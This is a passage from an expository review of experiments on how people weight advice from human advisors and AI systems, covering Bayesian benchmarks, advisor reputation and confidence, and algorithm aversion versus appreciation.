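| 90% | 97% | 7 points | 0.73 |

In general, if the advice multiplies the odds by *L* and the prior is *p*, then

weight on advice = *p*(*L* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*L* − 1))

This weight increases with *p*, as in the earlier example of advice that tripled the odds, so a perfect Bayesian gives the least weight to the advice they find most surprising.

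The shift in percentage points, by contrast, is largest for judges with moderate priors and shrinks towards zero as the prior approaches 0% or 100%. A Bayesian who is nearly certain hardly moves, whether the advisor agrees or disagrees, and one who is completely certain never moves.

### Guessing ages with an AI assistant

People did almost the opposite in an experiment reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026). DGP stands for data-generating process, which here means the way the advisor arrives at its recommendations. Each of the 377 participants, US residents recruited online, saw 160 photographs of faces, half of people over 21 and half of people under 21. For each photograph, they stated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an "AI Assistant" recommend either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then change their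 answer. The recommendation didn't indicate how sure the AI was.

The recommendations came from a real image model and were right about 76% of the time. Each participant's chance of a bonus depended on one randomly chosen answer, from before or after the advice, so they had a financial reason to take both answers seriously. After excluding the few rounds that ran over the time limit, Kovach and colleagues had 60,252 pairs of prior and posterior beliefs.

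Participants who were nearly sure hardly moved when the AI agreed. Those who had put the probability of "over 21" at 90% or more changed it by less than one point on average when the AI recommended "over 21". Participants moved most when they were nearly sure and the AI disagreed. Those with priors of at most 10% went from an average of 2.5% to 31.8% after an "over 21" recommendation, and those with priors of 90% or more went from 97.6% to 77.6% after "under 21". Participants who leaned only slightly against the AI's recommendation, with priors within ten points of 50%, moved about 8 points towards it.

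Kovach and colleagues also estimated the point at which agreement stopped having any effect. On average, participants didn't move after an "over 21" recommendation if their prior was above about 62%, or after "under 21" if it was below about 31%. In the middle of the range, this meant ignoring useful advice. Given this AI's actual error rates, a Bayesian at 70% who saw "over 21" would move to about 87%, if the AI's errors were unrelated to their own.

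This is also surprising because Schultze and colleagues found that judges became more confident when the advice was close to their own estimate. A participant who felt more confident could have moved from 70% to 80%. One possible reason for the difference is that judges could raise a rating on a 1-to-7 scale without penalty, whereas a higher probability reduces the chance of the bonus if it is wrong. Another is that "more likely" adds little for someone who already thinks so, while a number close to one's own feels like a coincidence that needs explaining.

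Overall, participants kept their prior on 78.6% of trials. If a probability above 50% counts as a judgment of "over 21", their accuracy rose from 61.8% before the advice to 66.2% after it. They could have reached about 76% by copying the AI every time.

### Differences between people, and the effect of accuracy information

The averages combine people who behaved differently. Of the 377 participants, 32 never changed an answer, 302 changed some but fewer than half, and 43 changed half or more. Most participants passed statistical tests for moving towards the AI and for moving more when it contradicted them, but someone who never moves also passes, so passing is weak evidence about how any individual behaved. Only 46.7% showed a clear point beyond which agreement had no effect.

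Participants who thought the AI was accurate gave its advice more weight, and those who were confident in their own judgment gave it less. Kovach and colleagues asked about both only after the last face, so the answers may partly reflect how participants had already treated the advice.

Before starting, about half of the participants read that the AI was right about 76% of the time and did better than most people. With each recommendation, they also saw how often the AI was right for each age group. This information changed very little. Both groups left their answer unchanged on 78.6% of trials, and their final accuracy was practically the same. The point at which agreement stopped mattering after an "over 21" recommendation was 59% with the information and 64% without it.

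The information may have told people what they already believed. Participants who didn't receive it guessed that the AI was right 67% of the time, and those who did receive it said 68%, even though they had read the correct figure. Accuracy information could therefore still help people who are badly mistaken about an advisor. The result resembles that of Zonca and colleagues, whose judges gave an advisor about the same weight whether they saw its accuracy figures or had to learn from feedback.

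### Why two other rules fitted better than Bayes' rule

Economists often describe imperfect updating with a distorted form of Bayes' rule, which Grether introduced in 1980. Kovach and colleagues used a version of it:

posterior odds = *e*^α × (likelihood ratio)^β₁ × (prior odds)^β₂

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the recommendation favours one answer over the other. If β₁ and β₂ are 1 and α is 0, the model reduces to Bayes' rule. A β₁ below 1 means people treat the advice as weaker evidence than it is, a β₂ below 1 means they give too little weight to their prior, and α allows for a general lean towards "over 21". The best-fitting values were 0.51 for β₁, 0.78 for β₂ and 0.14 for α.

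The other two rules don't use a likelihood ratio. Ke, Wu and Zhao proposed the contraction rule, in which the judge moves a fixed share of the way towards a typical belief that fits the recommendation. After "over 21", participants moved about 30% of the way towards 85%, and after "under 21", they moved about 23% of the way towards 14%.

In weighted inertial updating, judges change their belief only if it conflicts with the recommendation. When the recommendation is that a person is "more likely over 21", judges who already put the probability above 50% keep their estimate. Judges below 50% move part of the way to 50%, the nearest belief that fits the recommendation. The best estimate was that they move 56% of the way.

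The table applies the fitted rules to typical priors. Each figure is the probability that the person is over 21. Kovach and colleagues give only the size of the shift for moderate priors, so the rows for 45% and 55% assume a prior in the middle of the range.

| Prior and recommendation | Participants | Bayes' rule | Distorted Bayes | Contraction | Inertial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, "over 21" | 32% | 7% | 10% | 27% | 29% |
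| 45%, "over 21" | 53% | 69% | 62% | 57% | 48% |
| 55%, "under 21" | 47% | 23% | 40% | 46% | 52% |
| 97.6%, "under 21" | 78% | 91% | 91% | 78% | 71% |

The distorted rule fails because it still multiplies the odds. To move someone from 2.5% to 32%, it would have to treat the advice as very strong evidence, and it would then predict far too large a shift at 45%. The contraction and inertial rules both predict the largest shifts where the disagreement is greatest. However, the contraction rule wrongly predicts that a participant at 95% will fall to 92% when the AI agrees, whereas the inertial rule correctly predicts no change.

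When Kovach and colleagues fitted the rules to 70% of the data and tested them on the rest, the distorted Bayes' rule had a mean squared error of 0.0402, and each of the other two had 0.0336. By another measure, the distorted rule captured 42% of the predictable variation in posteriors and the other two about 91%. The advantage of the inertial rule doesn't come from flexibility, since it has only one adjustable number and the distorted Bayes' rule has three. A version in which people can choose thresholds other than 50% did slightly better still. (Kovach and Tserenjigmid helped to develop the inertial rule, but they had registered the plan to compare it with Bayesian models before collecting the data.)

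No single rule described everyone. When Kovach and colleagues sorted participants into two types, the distorted Bayes' rule better described about a third of them, and the more flexible inertial rule better described the other two thirds.

A defender of Bayes' rule could reply that a participant who says 2% doesn't mean it. People who are wrong about so many faces should not be that certain, and they have good reason to reconsider when a fairly accurate AI contradicts them. Moving to 32% may then be more sensible than moving to 7%, the Bayesian answer if the 2% is taken at face value. In one check, Kovach and colleagues allowed for less extreme underlying beliefs, and the distorted rule still fitted worst.

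They also considered a Bayesian who thinks that the AI's reliability varies from face to face. This person could justify almost any change from a prior between 0 and 100%, so the theory would rule out very little. It would still imply that someone who starts at exactly 0% or 100% never changes their estimate.

Participants may also have thought carefully about the advice only when it seemed worthwhile. Kovach and colleagues calculated that Bayesian updating would have brought the largest gains when the AI contradicted a nearly certain participant, and almost none when it agreed with one. Someone who thought carefully only when they were nearly certain and the AI disagreed would produce much the same pattern without following either of the alternative rules.

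The wording probably also contributed. "More likely over 21" prompts people to check which side of 50% they are on, and "83% likely" might not. Kovach and colleagues examined this in data from an earlier study by Agarwal and others, in which radiologists received an AI's probabilities for findings on X-rays. When the AI was fairly sure, the radiologists also changed their estimates more if it contradicted an extreme prior than if their prior was moderate. Kovach and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, partly because it is harder to say what counts as a contradiction when the advice is a probability.

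## How an advisor's expertise and track record change the weight

Kovach and colleagues' participants used their AI assistant in much the same way whether or not they knew how accurate it was. Information about human advisors tends to make more difference. A judge may know an advisor's title, past accuracy and expressed confidence. These cues can conflict, as when a famous analyst has a poor record or a confident witness is wrong.

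### Descriptions of the advisor

In the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues, judges moved 48% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description was favourable (such as an expert), 37% when it was neutral (such as another participant) and 32% when it was unfavourable (such as a novice). In a model that also included the type of question and whether accuracy earned a reward, only the description had an effect of its own.

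They are inconsistent about advisors who sound poor. In their discussion, they write that judges treated these advisors no differently from neutral ones, and they explain this by risk aversion: judges fear an average advisor's bad advice more than they value the good advice, so they treat the average advisor like a bad one. But their own model shows a significant difference between the two (p = 0.037), so there may be nothing to explain. The sizes of the gaps are also uncertain. After a correction for possibly missing studies, the three weights become 41%, 36% and 29%, and the gap between poor and neutral advisors is then larger than the gap between neutral and good ones. (A separate test found no significant sign of missing studies in any of the three groups, so the correction may be unnecessary.)

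Bailey and colleagues also conclude that the weight judges give advice depends on how accurate they think it is, not on how accurate it really is. The evidence that actual accuracy doesn't matter is thin. They could code it for only 35% of the weights, so they left it out of the combined model. In a simpler analysis, it did predict the weight.

A weight of 48% is close to equal weighting, so Bailey and colleagues suggest that discounting may be less widespread than researchers have thought. But good advisors may deserve more than equal weight. Some of the "good" advice in the meta-analysis was the average of several earlier participants' estimates. If four people are each as accurate as the judge and all the errors are independent, the judge should give their average a weight of 80%.

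In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) varied judges' expertise by giving them a low, medium or high level of training on a prediction task. The judges then received advice but no further feedback. They took more advice from people with more experience than themselves, and the amount rose with the difference in experience. Even experienced judges took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer attributed to a reluctance to reject help completely.

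Judges may give a little weight to a much less accurate advisor out of politeness, but the advice can also deserve that weight if the advisor knows something the judge doesn't.

Experienced judges in *Taking advice* took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments as on the others. Accuracy explains this result less well. A high-stakes question doesn't by itself make the advisor more accurate relative to the judge, so the best weight should stay the same. Harvey and Fischer suggest that these judges wanted to share responsibility for a possible mistake.

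### How a reputation changes

When judges see the right answers, they can form their own opinion of an advisor. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) examined this in four studies in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. They measured the weight judges put on advice in three studies and what judges would pay for it in the fourth. Judges formed an opinion quickly and then revised it asymmetrically, which implies that an advisor can lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. Yaniv and Kleinberger connect this with the negativity effect, people's tendency to give bad information more weight than good.

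Judges could also be reasoning soundly when they give mistakes more weight than successes. Suppose errors follow bell curves centred on the truth, with a standard deviation of 10 for skilled advisors and 20 for unskilled ones. An estimate that is exactly right only doubles the odds that the advisor is skilled, because unskilled advisors are sometimes right by luck. An estimate that is wrong by 40 cuts the odds by a factor of about 200, because skilled advisors almost never miss by so much. The advisor would need eight perfect estimates to make up for that one mistake. To show that judges overreact to mistakes, a researcher would therefore have to compare their reactions with a calculation like this, not just show that mistakes count for more than successes.

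Other experiments suggest that a good reputation can also last too long. A summary published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes judges who initially overestimated their advisors' expertise and then interpreted what they saw to fit that opinion. When the researchers gave judges accurate expectations about each advisor, the bias disappeared. The two findings may differ because feedback showing an error of 40 is hard to explain away, while an advisor who wrongly predicts an uncertain event may just have been unlucky.

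### Titles and track records in share-price forecasts

*Evaluating expert advice in forecasting* (Önkal, Gönül and colleagues, 2017) separated the effect of an advisor's title from that of the advisor's record in four experiments. Judges saw a graph of a share's price over 30 weeks, forecast the next week's price, saw an advisor's forecast and could then revise their own. They did this for twelve real shares from the Istanbul stock exchange, with the names removed, and never learned the outcomes. All the judges in an experiment got the same advice, whatever they knew about its source.

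The first experiment tested the track record on 107 business students. Before making any forecasts, they looked at twelve other shares. One group saw forecasts that missed the real price by 3% on average, and another group saw forecasts that missed it by 15%. A control group saw the graphs and the outcomes but no forecasts. The second experiment, with 93 students, tested the title. Some judges read that the advice came from "a well-known financial analyst with extensive knowledge of stock price forecasting", some that it came from a taxi driver, and a control group read nothing about the source. (Taxi drivers in Turkey often talk about the economy with their passengers, so this was less absurd than it sounds.)

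| What judges knew about the advisor | Good record or title | Nothing | Poor record or title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track record (experiment 1) | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Title (experiment 2) | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Önkal and colleagues conclude that a good record increases an advisor's influence but a poor one doesn't reduce it. They also conclude that a low-status title reduces influence but a high-status one doesn't increase it. They suggest that people assume advice is credible until they have a reason to doubt it. However, the difference between the taxi driver and the unnamed source fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

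The contrast between records and titles comes almost entirely from the control groups. Good records and good titles led to similar weights, as did poor records and poor titles. But judges who knew nothing about the advisor gave the advice a weight of 0.18 in one experiment and 0.40 in the other. The first control group had studied twelve graphs and their outcomes without any advice, which may have made them more inclined to rely on themselves. Chance may also explain some of the difference, since the two groups had only 35 and 28 people. It is safer to conclude that both kinds of information matter than that one only helps advisors and the other only harms them.

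The result here also depends on the formula. The weights in the table count a move away from the advice as negative. Önkal and colleagues also calculated weights that ignore the minus signs. In the first experiment these were 0.44, 0.39 and 0.42, and did not differ significantly between the groups. Judges who had seen a poor record, or none, must therefore sometimes have moved away from the advice.

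In the last two experiments, judges knew both the advisor's title and track record. The third experiment used 65 students, and the fourth used 82 professionals who regularly gave or received financial advice and had an average of about ten years of work experience.

| Advisor | Weight given by students | Weight given by professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst with a good record | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Analyst with a poor record | 0.15 | 0.36 |
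| Taxi driver with a good record | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Taxi driver with a poor record | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The record had a significant effect for both students and professionals, but the title had one only for professionals. Önkal and colleagues infer that students disregard an advisor's status when they see a track record, while professionals remain sensitive to status, perhaps because they care about their own.

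Judging by the weights, the main difference between the two groups seems to be that the professionals relied less on the analyst's record. The record was worth about 0.23 among the students and only 0.09 among the professionals. The analyst's title was worth 0.07 on average among the students and 0.11 among the professionals, which isn't a large difference, and the student sample was smaller. These figures leave out responses outside the ordinary range from 0 to 1, which made up about 11% of the students' responses and more than a quarter of the professionals'.

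### When a title should count

A title is evidence of good advice only if people who have it are more accurate than people who don't. Suppose that half of untitled advisors are skilled, with errors of 10, and the other half have errors of 20, as the judge does. If nine in ten titled advisors are skilled, and everyone's errors are independent, the best weight is 0.62 for an untitled advisor's advice and 0.75 for a titled advisor's. If half of titled advisors are skilled, the title should not change the weight.

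Once an advisor has even a short track record, a useful title adds little. After twelve forecasts with a typical error of 10, the best weight in this example is 0.79 for the untitled advisor and 0.80 for the titled one. After twelve with a typical error of 20, it is 0.50 for both. By this standard, the professionals should have weighted advice from an analyst and a taxi driver with the same record almost equally.

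They might answer that twelve share prices prove little. Önkal and colleagues point out that a short run of accurate stock market forecasts can be luck, and a professional may know this better than a student. That would justify giving the record less weight, but it doesn't obviously justify relying on the title instead. If forecasts of next week's share price are mostly right or wrong by luck, analysts have little skill for the title to indicate. Önkal and colleagues cite Armstrong's 1980 "seer-sucker" theory that people will pay large sums for experts' forecasts even when these are inaccurate.

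### Confidence, and what happens when it proves unfounded

A judge who doesn't know an advisor's title or track record may still know how confident the advisor is. Önkal and colleagues describe a 2005 study in which Van Swol and Sniezek found that, of five factors, the advisor's confidence had the largest effect on whether judges accepted advice. The other four were the advisor's accuracy, the judge's trust, the judge's earlier relationship with the advisor, and the judge's power to pay for the advice.

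This may have been sensible, because in experiments where real advisors state their own confidence, the more confident ones are often more accurate. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, therefore varied confidence and accuracy separately. Their 184 participants, mostly students, estimated people's weight from photographs of the head and shoulders. For each photograph, they divided 100% among fourteen ten-pound bands, according to how likely they thought each was. They then saw which band their advisor favoured and how confident the advisor was in it, and could revise their answer. They knew that the advisor had seen a full-body picture.

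The advisors were fictional. Some gave an average confidence of 95% and others 30%. On the first five photographs, each advisor was either always right or always wrong by two to four bands, and participants learned the true weight after each photograph. On the last five, the advice was always correct, but participants saw neither a confidence rating nor the true weight. They then rated the advisor's credibility.

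Confidence helped accurate advisors, but advisors who were confident and wrong received low ratings. Sah and colleagues call this the calibration hypothesis because it implies that people judge advisors by whether their confidence matches their accuracy. A well-calibrated advisor who claims 95% confidence would get five answers in a row wrong about once in three million attempts. One who claims only 30% would do so about one time in six, so five mistakes are no reason to think that this advisor misjudged their own accuracy. The mistakes are still a reason to give this advisor little weight, because even well-calibrated advice is not much use if it is usually wrong.

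This experiment made unfounded confidence very easy to detect. In a second study, feedback about accuracy was either unavailable or had to be bought, and confident advisors had more influence whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying information about the performance of more confident advisors. This is close to the opposite of what they should do, because checking could prevent a large mistake when a judge is about to adopt a confident advisor's answer, but makes little difference when a hesitant advisor has barely changed the judge's estimate.

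Unfounded confidence also misled the judges in Zonca and colleagues' study, even though they received feedback on every trial. Their advisors were right on some trials and wrong on others, which is harder to learn from than five straight mistakes. Outside the laboratory, an overconfident advisor probably loses more influence through a few glaring errors than through a mediocre record.

### Advisors who trust the judge

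Judges also respond to behaviour that gives no information about an advisor's knowledge. Haran and Weisel (2025), in *Trust is a two-way street*, had people play a trust game before receiving advice. The future advisor had ten points and could give the judge all of them or only one. The experimenters tripled whatever the advisor gave, and the judge would decide at the end of the session how much to give back. An advisor who gave all ten points was trusting the judge to return a fair share.

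The judge then did an unrelated task with advice from this person. In the first study, 184 judges saw a grid of coloured cells for one second and decided which of two colours was more common. The advisor had seen the grid for eight seconds. When the two disagreed, judges switched to the advisor's answer 62.5% of the time if the advisor had trusted them and 37.6% if not.

Later studies used a task for which Haran and Weisel could calculate the optimal weight. A grid hid 100 numbers, and the judge had to estimate their average after seeing some of them. In one study, 404 judges saw ten numbers each and knew whether an advisor had seen twenty or five. The optimal weight was 0.72 for the better-informed advisors and 0.31 for the others.

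Judges gave the better-informed advisors too little weight, but judges whose advisor had trusted them came closer to the optimum. When the advisor was poorly informed, being trusted led judges to give the advice too much weight, while judges whose advisor had distrusted them were close to the optimum. Being trusted therefore made judges more willing to follow advice but no better at telling good advice from bad.

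The study is also an unusually clean test of how people use information about expertise, because the number of cells an advisor had seen determined how accurate the advice was likely to be. Haran and Weisel's regression results imply that judges gave the better-informed advisors about 0.2 more weight, while the optimal weight was 0.41 higher. The judges therefore made roughly half the adjustment they should have, and Zonca and colleagues' judges also adjusted too little.

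Another study, with 609 judges, examined why trust matters. Some judges got advice from the person who had trusted or distrusted them in the game. Others had only watched their advisor play with a third person. The rest played with one person and got advice from someone else, who had not played.

| Who the advisor was | Weight after distrust | Weight after trust |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's partner in the game | 0.45 | 0.65 |
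| Someone the judge watched playing with a third person | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Someone who had not played | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The difference in the last row was not significant, so neither a good mood nor the extra points can explain much of the effect. Compared with advisors who had not played, distrustful advisors lost more influence than trusting ones gained. This suggests that showing distrust reduces an advisor's influence more than showing trust increases it, although Haran and Weisel did not set out to test this comparison.

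Judges may have followed the advice to return a favour, but advisors gained nothing when they did, because advisors earned lottery tickets only for accuracy. Judges could return the favour with points at the end, and the number of points they gave back was mostly unrelated to how much advice they took.

Judges may also have thought that trusting advisors were more competent. Across three studies, they credited trusting advisors with about one more accurate answer out of eight than distrustful advisors, even though the advice was identical. But judges gave these ratings after using the advice, so they may have been justifying what they had already done. To avoid this, Haran and Weisel described a workplace scenario to 202 employed people, who rated a senior colleague before saying whether they would follow the colleague's recommendation. Both the colleague's apparent competence and the wish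 to reciprocate helped to explain the answers. These were predictions about an imagined colleague, though, and people may not know how they would really behave.

### Judging the advisor by the advice

Sometimes the advice itself is the only evidence about the advisor. An advisor who says something improbable is more likely to be a bad one. Economists have used this idea to predict that experts will try to seem competent by telling clients what the clients already believe.

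*Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026) tested whether people make this inference. Its 307 participants guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a jar with six or seven green balls and three or four blue ones. The advisor was a computer program, so participants had no reason to question its motives. The program was equally likely to be perfect, meaning it always named the right colour, or defective, meaning it was right only half the time. Participants got free advice on a first ball and could then buy advice from the same program on a second. They did not learn in between whether the first advice had been right.

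With seven green balls, a perfect advisor names green 70% of the time and a defective one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the advisor is perfect should rise from 50% to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), or 58%, after the advice "green", and fall to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or about 38%, after "blue". After "blue", the advice is no longer worth buying, because it would be right 69% of the time, while simply guessing green is right 70% of the time.

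Participants hardly used the advice to judge the advisor. About half did not change their opinion of the advisor, and people were as likely to buy more advice after "blue" as after "green". Between 22% and 34% either bought all the advice on offer or bought none. Many of the others tended to repeat their previous purchase if their last guess had been right, even though each round had a new advisor. The advice did affect their guesses about the ball, however, and they followed "green" more readily than "blue", as they should have.

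Participants lost few points by making this mistake. A correct guess earned 500 points and advice cost 5, so a participant who bought and followed useless advice after "blue" lost about 11 points on average. With six green balls, buying was worthwhile whatever the first advice had been. Participants also had no financial reason to report their beliefs about the advisor accurately. They might have thought harder about the advisor if more had been at stake.

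People also have no attachment to a prior about coloured balls. Bregolin and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Schoar and Sun in which participants rated financial advice more highly when it matched their existing view of the best investment strategy. Pescetelli and Yeung's judges likewise learned to trust advisors who agreed with them on questions where the judges felt sure. People may therefore judge an advisor by agreement when they have their own opinion to compare with the advice, but not when they are comparing it with a probability the experimenter gave them.

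## Whether people weight a human's advice differently from an AI's

The computer advisor in Bregolin and colleagues' study had no motives to question, but people may treat a program's advice differently from a person's for other reasons too. Researchers have studied this in two ways, and the results are easy to confuse.

In a label experiment, all judges see the same advice, but the researchers tell some that it came from a person and others that it came from an algorithm. If the weights differ, the label must be the cause. In other experiments, people actually advise one group and an AI advises another. These judges may respond to the label, but also to any differences in the advice's accuracy, distance from the judge's estimate or quality of writing. Such experiments show what happens when an AI replaces a human advisor, but not whether judges care that it is an AI.

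Judges show algorithm aversion if they give the same advice less weight when they think it came from an algorithm rather than a person, and algorithm appreciation if they give it more. Many researchers use the two terms more loosely, to describe which kind of advisor people choose or like better. This difference in usage accounts for part of the disagreement about whether aversion or appreciation is more common.

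Weighting a human's advice differently from an AI's isn't necessarily a mistake. A judge who has learned that algorithms are good at a task and strangers are not should give the algorithm's advice more weight, even if both give the same answer this time.

### Early experiments pointed in opposite directions

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) traces the belief that people distrust algorithms to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued in 1954 that simple formulas predicted better than human experts and met with scepticism from the experts. Researchers first tested this distrust decades later, with mixed results. People preferred their friends' recommendations of books and films to those of a recommender system, but on logic problems they agreed more with an argument from an "expert system" than with the same argument from a human.

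In 2009, Önkal and colleagues ran a label experiment with share-price forecasts. Judges moved further towards a forecast when they thought it came from a human expert than when they thought it came from a statistical method. This is algorithm aversion in the strict sense, but the human in the comparison was an expert.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularized the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Their participants chose whether to rely on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's (their own or someone else's), instead of revising an estimate. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than the person, and they were more tolerant of the person's mistakes. Seeing an algorithm err is a good reason to think less of it, but not to switch to a less accurate forecaster.

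Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers often cite this paper as evidence that people generally avoid algorithms, which it does not show. Participants in its control conditions, who had not seen the algorithm err, chose the algorithm more often than the human.

People also lose trust in human advisors who make mistakes. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with an advisor who sometimes overlooked an invalid choice. Participants trusted the advisor less after such an error, even though the final schedule was always correct. When an AI assistant caught the error, their trust in the AI did not increase.

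Logg and colleagues returned to the judge-advisor design. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. The advice was the average estimate of 415 earlier participants, and it was one pound below the person's true weight. Half of the judges read that it was the average of earlier participants' estimates, and the other half read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true. On average, judges gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to the algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people.

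Logg and colleagues found the same preference for an algorithm's advice when 215 people forecast how songs would rank in the next week's charts, and when 286 people predicted how attractive someone would find a potential date. They described the dating experiment to 199 researchers, who predicted that people would give the algorithm's advice less weight than advice from people.

These results are compatible with people often preferring their own forecast to an algorithm's. Suppose a judge gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and a person's 0.30. That is 50% more weight for the algorithm than for the person, but the judge still gives their own estimate more weight than either. If the judge has to choose between their own estimate and the algorithm's, they will probably keep their own, and the researcher may conclude that they dislike algorithms. But they would also have rejected a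 human advisor's estimate. In another experiment, with 403 people, Logg and colleagues found that appreciation of the algorithm was weaker when participants chose between its estimate and their own than when they chose between its estimate and another person's.

Control over the final answer may also help explain the difference. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, cite a later study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people relied more on an algorithm when they could adjust its answer slightly. Judges can always adjust the advice they receive, so the judge-advisor design itself may reduce aversion to algorithms.

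Mistakes may matter less in this design too. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues ran two preregistered studies that tried to produce aversion by giving judges feedback showing that the algorithm was good but not perfect. They varied only the label on the advice. Judges still discounted advice less when they thought it came from an algorithm. The researchers had expected advice from a human and an algorithm together to get even more weight, but judges gave it no more than they gave the algorithm's advice alone.

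### What the description implies about the advisor

The label "person" can cover a famous analyst or a stranger on the internet, and "algorithm" can cover a weather model or a few lines of code. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the expert?*, showed that this breadth could explain much of the conflict between findings of algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion. By changing only the descriptions of the human and the algorithm, they produced appreciation in one experiment and aversion in another. Participants relied more on whichever advisor sounded more competent.

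Önkal's judges compared a statistical method with an expert, while Logg's mostly compared an algorithm with ordinary participants. Both groups could have been giving more weight to whichever source seemed to have more expertise.

The descriptions can also change how much weight the advice deserves. In another test, with 671 people, Logg and colleagues attributed the advice either to one participant picked at random from a group of 314 or to an algorithm that used all 314 estimates. A judge as accurate as the single participant should give that person's estimate a weight of 0.5 but, if everyone's errors are independent, should give the average of all 314 a weight close to 1. A sensible judge would therefore favour the algorithm because it uses more information, and would do the same if a person had calculated the average.

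The first experiment avoids this problem because both descriptions referred to a group of earlier participants, so it is better evidence that the word "algorithm" itself has an effect. But some judges may have thought that an algorithm that "ran calculations" did something more sophisticated than take an average.

The judge's expertise also matters. Logg and colleagues compared 301 laypeople with 70 national security professionals who made forecasts regularly. The professionals relied less on the algorithm's advice than the laypeople did, which made them less accurate. But in Rebholz's reanalysis, the professionals gave less weight to advice of every kind, so they may have distrusted advice in general rather than algorithms specifically.

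### Does the label change whether people use advice, or how much?

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, tested the effect of labelling advice as human or AI on four tasks, with different groups of US participants. Each task had 32 two-choice questions, such as whether a painting was Baroque or Romantic, or whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice on the same scale next to a small icon of a person or a computer, and could then move the slider again.

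The advice came from the average answers of about 50 earlier participants. The computer shifted half of it towards or away from the correct answer, by a fifth of the scale, to make it more varied and less accurate. All participants read that their advisor was right 80% of the time, and nobody learned the correct answers during the task.

Vodrahalli and colleagues counted an answer as changed if the participant moved the slider by at least the width of its knob, 3.5% of the scale.

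| Task | Participants | Expected to do better | Answers changed, human label | Answers changed, AI label | Accuracy gain, human label | Accuracy gain, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | 147 | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% | 7.1 points | 11.8 points |
| City in a photograph | 94 | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% | 3.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Income from census data | 98 | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% | 2.4 points | 3.5 points |
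| Sarcasm in a comment | 97 | Humans | 39.8% | 34.0% | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |

Participants used the AI's advice more often in the three tasks where they expected an AI to do better than the average person, and less often in the one where they expected the opposite. They reported this expectation at the end, so they might have adjusted it to fit what they had done. But Vodrahalli and colleagues asked a smaller group before and after the task and found no systematic change.

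When judges did change their answers, the weight they gave the advice did not differ significantly between the two labels in any task. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that judges first decide whether to use the advice ("activation") and then how much ("integration"), and that the label affects only the first decision. Himmelstein's model is similar but also separates adopting the advice from compromising.

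If this is right, the average weight on advice changes in proportion to the share of answers that change. Judges would give advice about paintings roughly 14% more weight under the AI label (52.3 divided by 46.0), and advice about sarcasm about 15% less. Both effects are modest. In the regression, an AI label raised the odds of changing an answer by about 18%, controlling for which advisor the participant thought was better. Advice that agreed with the participant's first answer lowered those odds by almost 80%.

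The evidence about the second decision, how much to change an answer, is weaker than the evidence about the first, whether to change it at all. The label each participant saw was random, but participants chose which answers to change. If the AI label persuaded some reluctant people to make small changes, it would lower the average change among those who moved and could hide a real effect on everyone else. Finding no significant difference also does not prove that there is none.

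Participants' expectations also did not always predict whether they used the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated the painting task with other groups, telling one that the advisor was right 65% of the time and another that it was right 95% of the time. Participants who thought their kind of advisor, human or AI, was the better one were no more likely to use its advice in the 65% group, and seemed less likely to in the 95% group.

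The two-stage pattern was much the same among about 200 participants from the UK and about 200 from Asia, although the effect of expectations in Asia was too small to distinguish from chance.

Vodrahalli and colleagues also showed 37 dermatologists photographs of skin lesions and asked whether they would order a biopsy. This time the advice came from a real image model, but it was again labeled as coming from either an AI or a human. The dermatologists changed 29.7% of their answers when they thought the advice came from an AI and 29.8% when they thought it came from a human, and their accuracy rose by about six points in both cases. Those with more years in practice changed their answers less often. The researchers say that the effect of prior belief had the same sign as among laypeople, but their estimate of its effect on whether dermatologists used the advice is negative, with a margin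 of error that includes both signs. Doctors also usually get human advice from colleagues they know, whereas the human in this study was an anonymous icon.

In 2026, Kovach and colleagues returned to the data from the four lay tasks and plotted participants' answers after the advice against their answers before it. The plots for the two labels looked similar. They take this as tentative evidence that people may update their answers in the same way whatever the label.

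The plots are consistent with the original finding, because an effect of this size would be hard to see on a graph. If six more answers in every hundred change, and each moves 20 points on a 100-point scale, the average shifts by 1.2 points. If the plots combine all four tasks, the opposite result for sarcasm would make the difference even smaller.

Kovach and colleagues also raise a problem with label experiments. To give both groups the same advice, researchers must either deceive some judges about its source or find human advisors who answer as the AI does. In their own experiment on ages, participants' judgments correlated only 0.23 with the AI's recommendations. A human advisor whose answers matched the AI's would therefore be unusual, and judges who guess what a typical person would say may find the advice odd. Logg and colleagues avoided deception by using an average of people's answers,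 which is also the output of a very simple algorithm.

### ChatGPT, classmates and linguists

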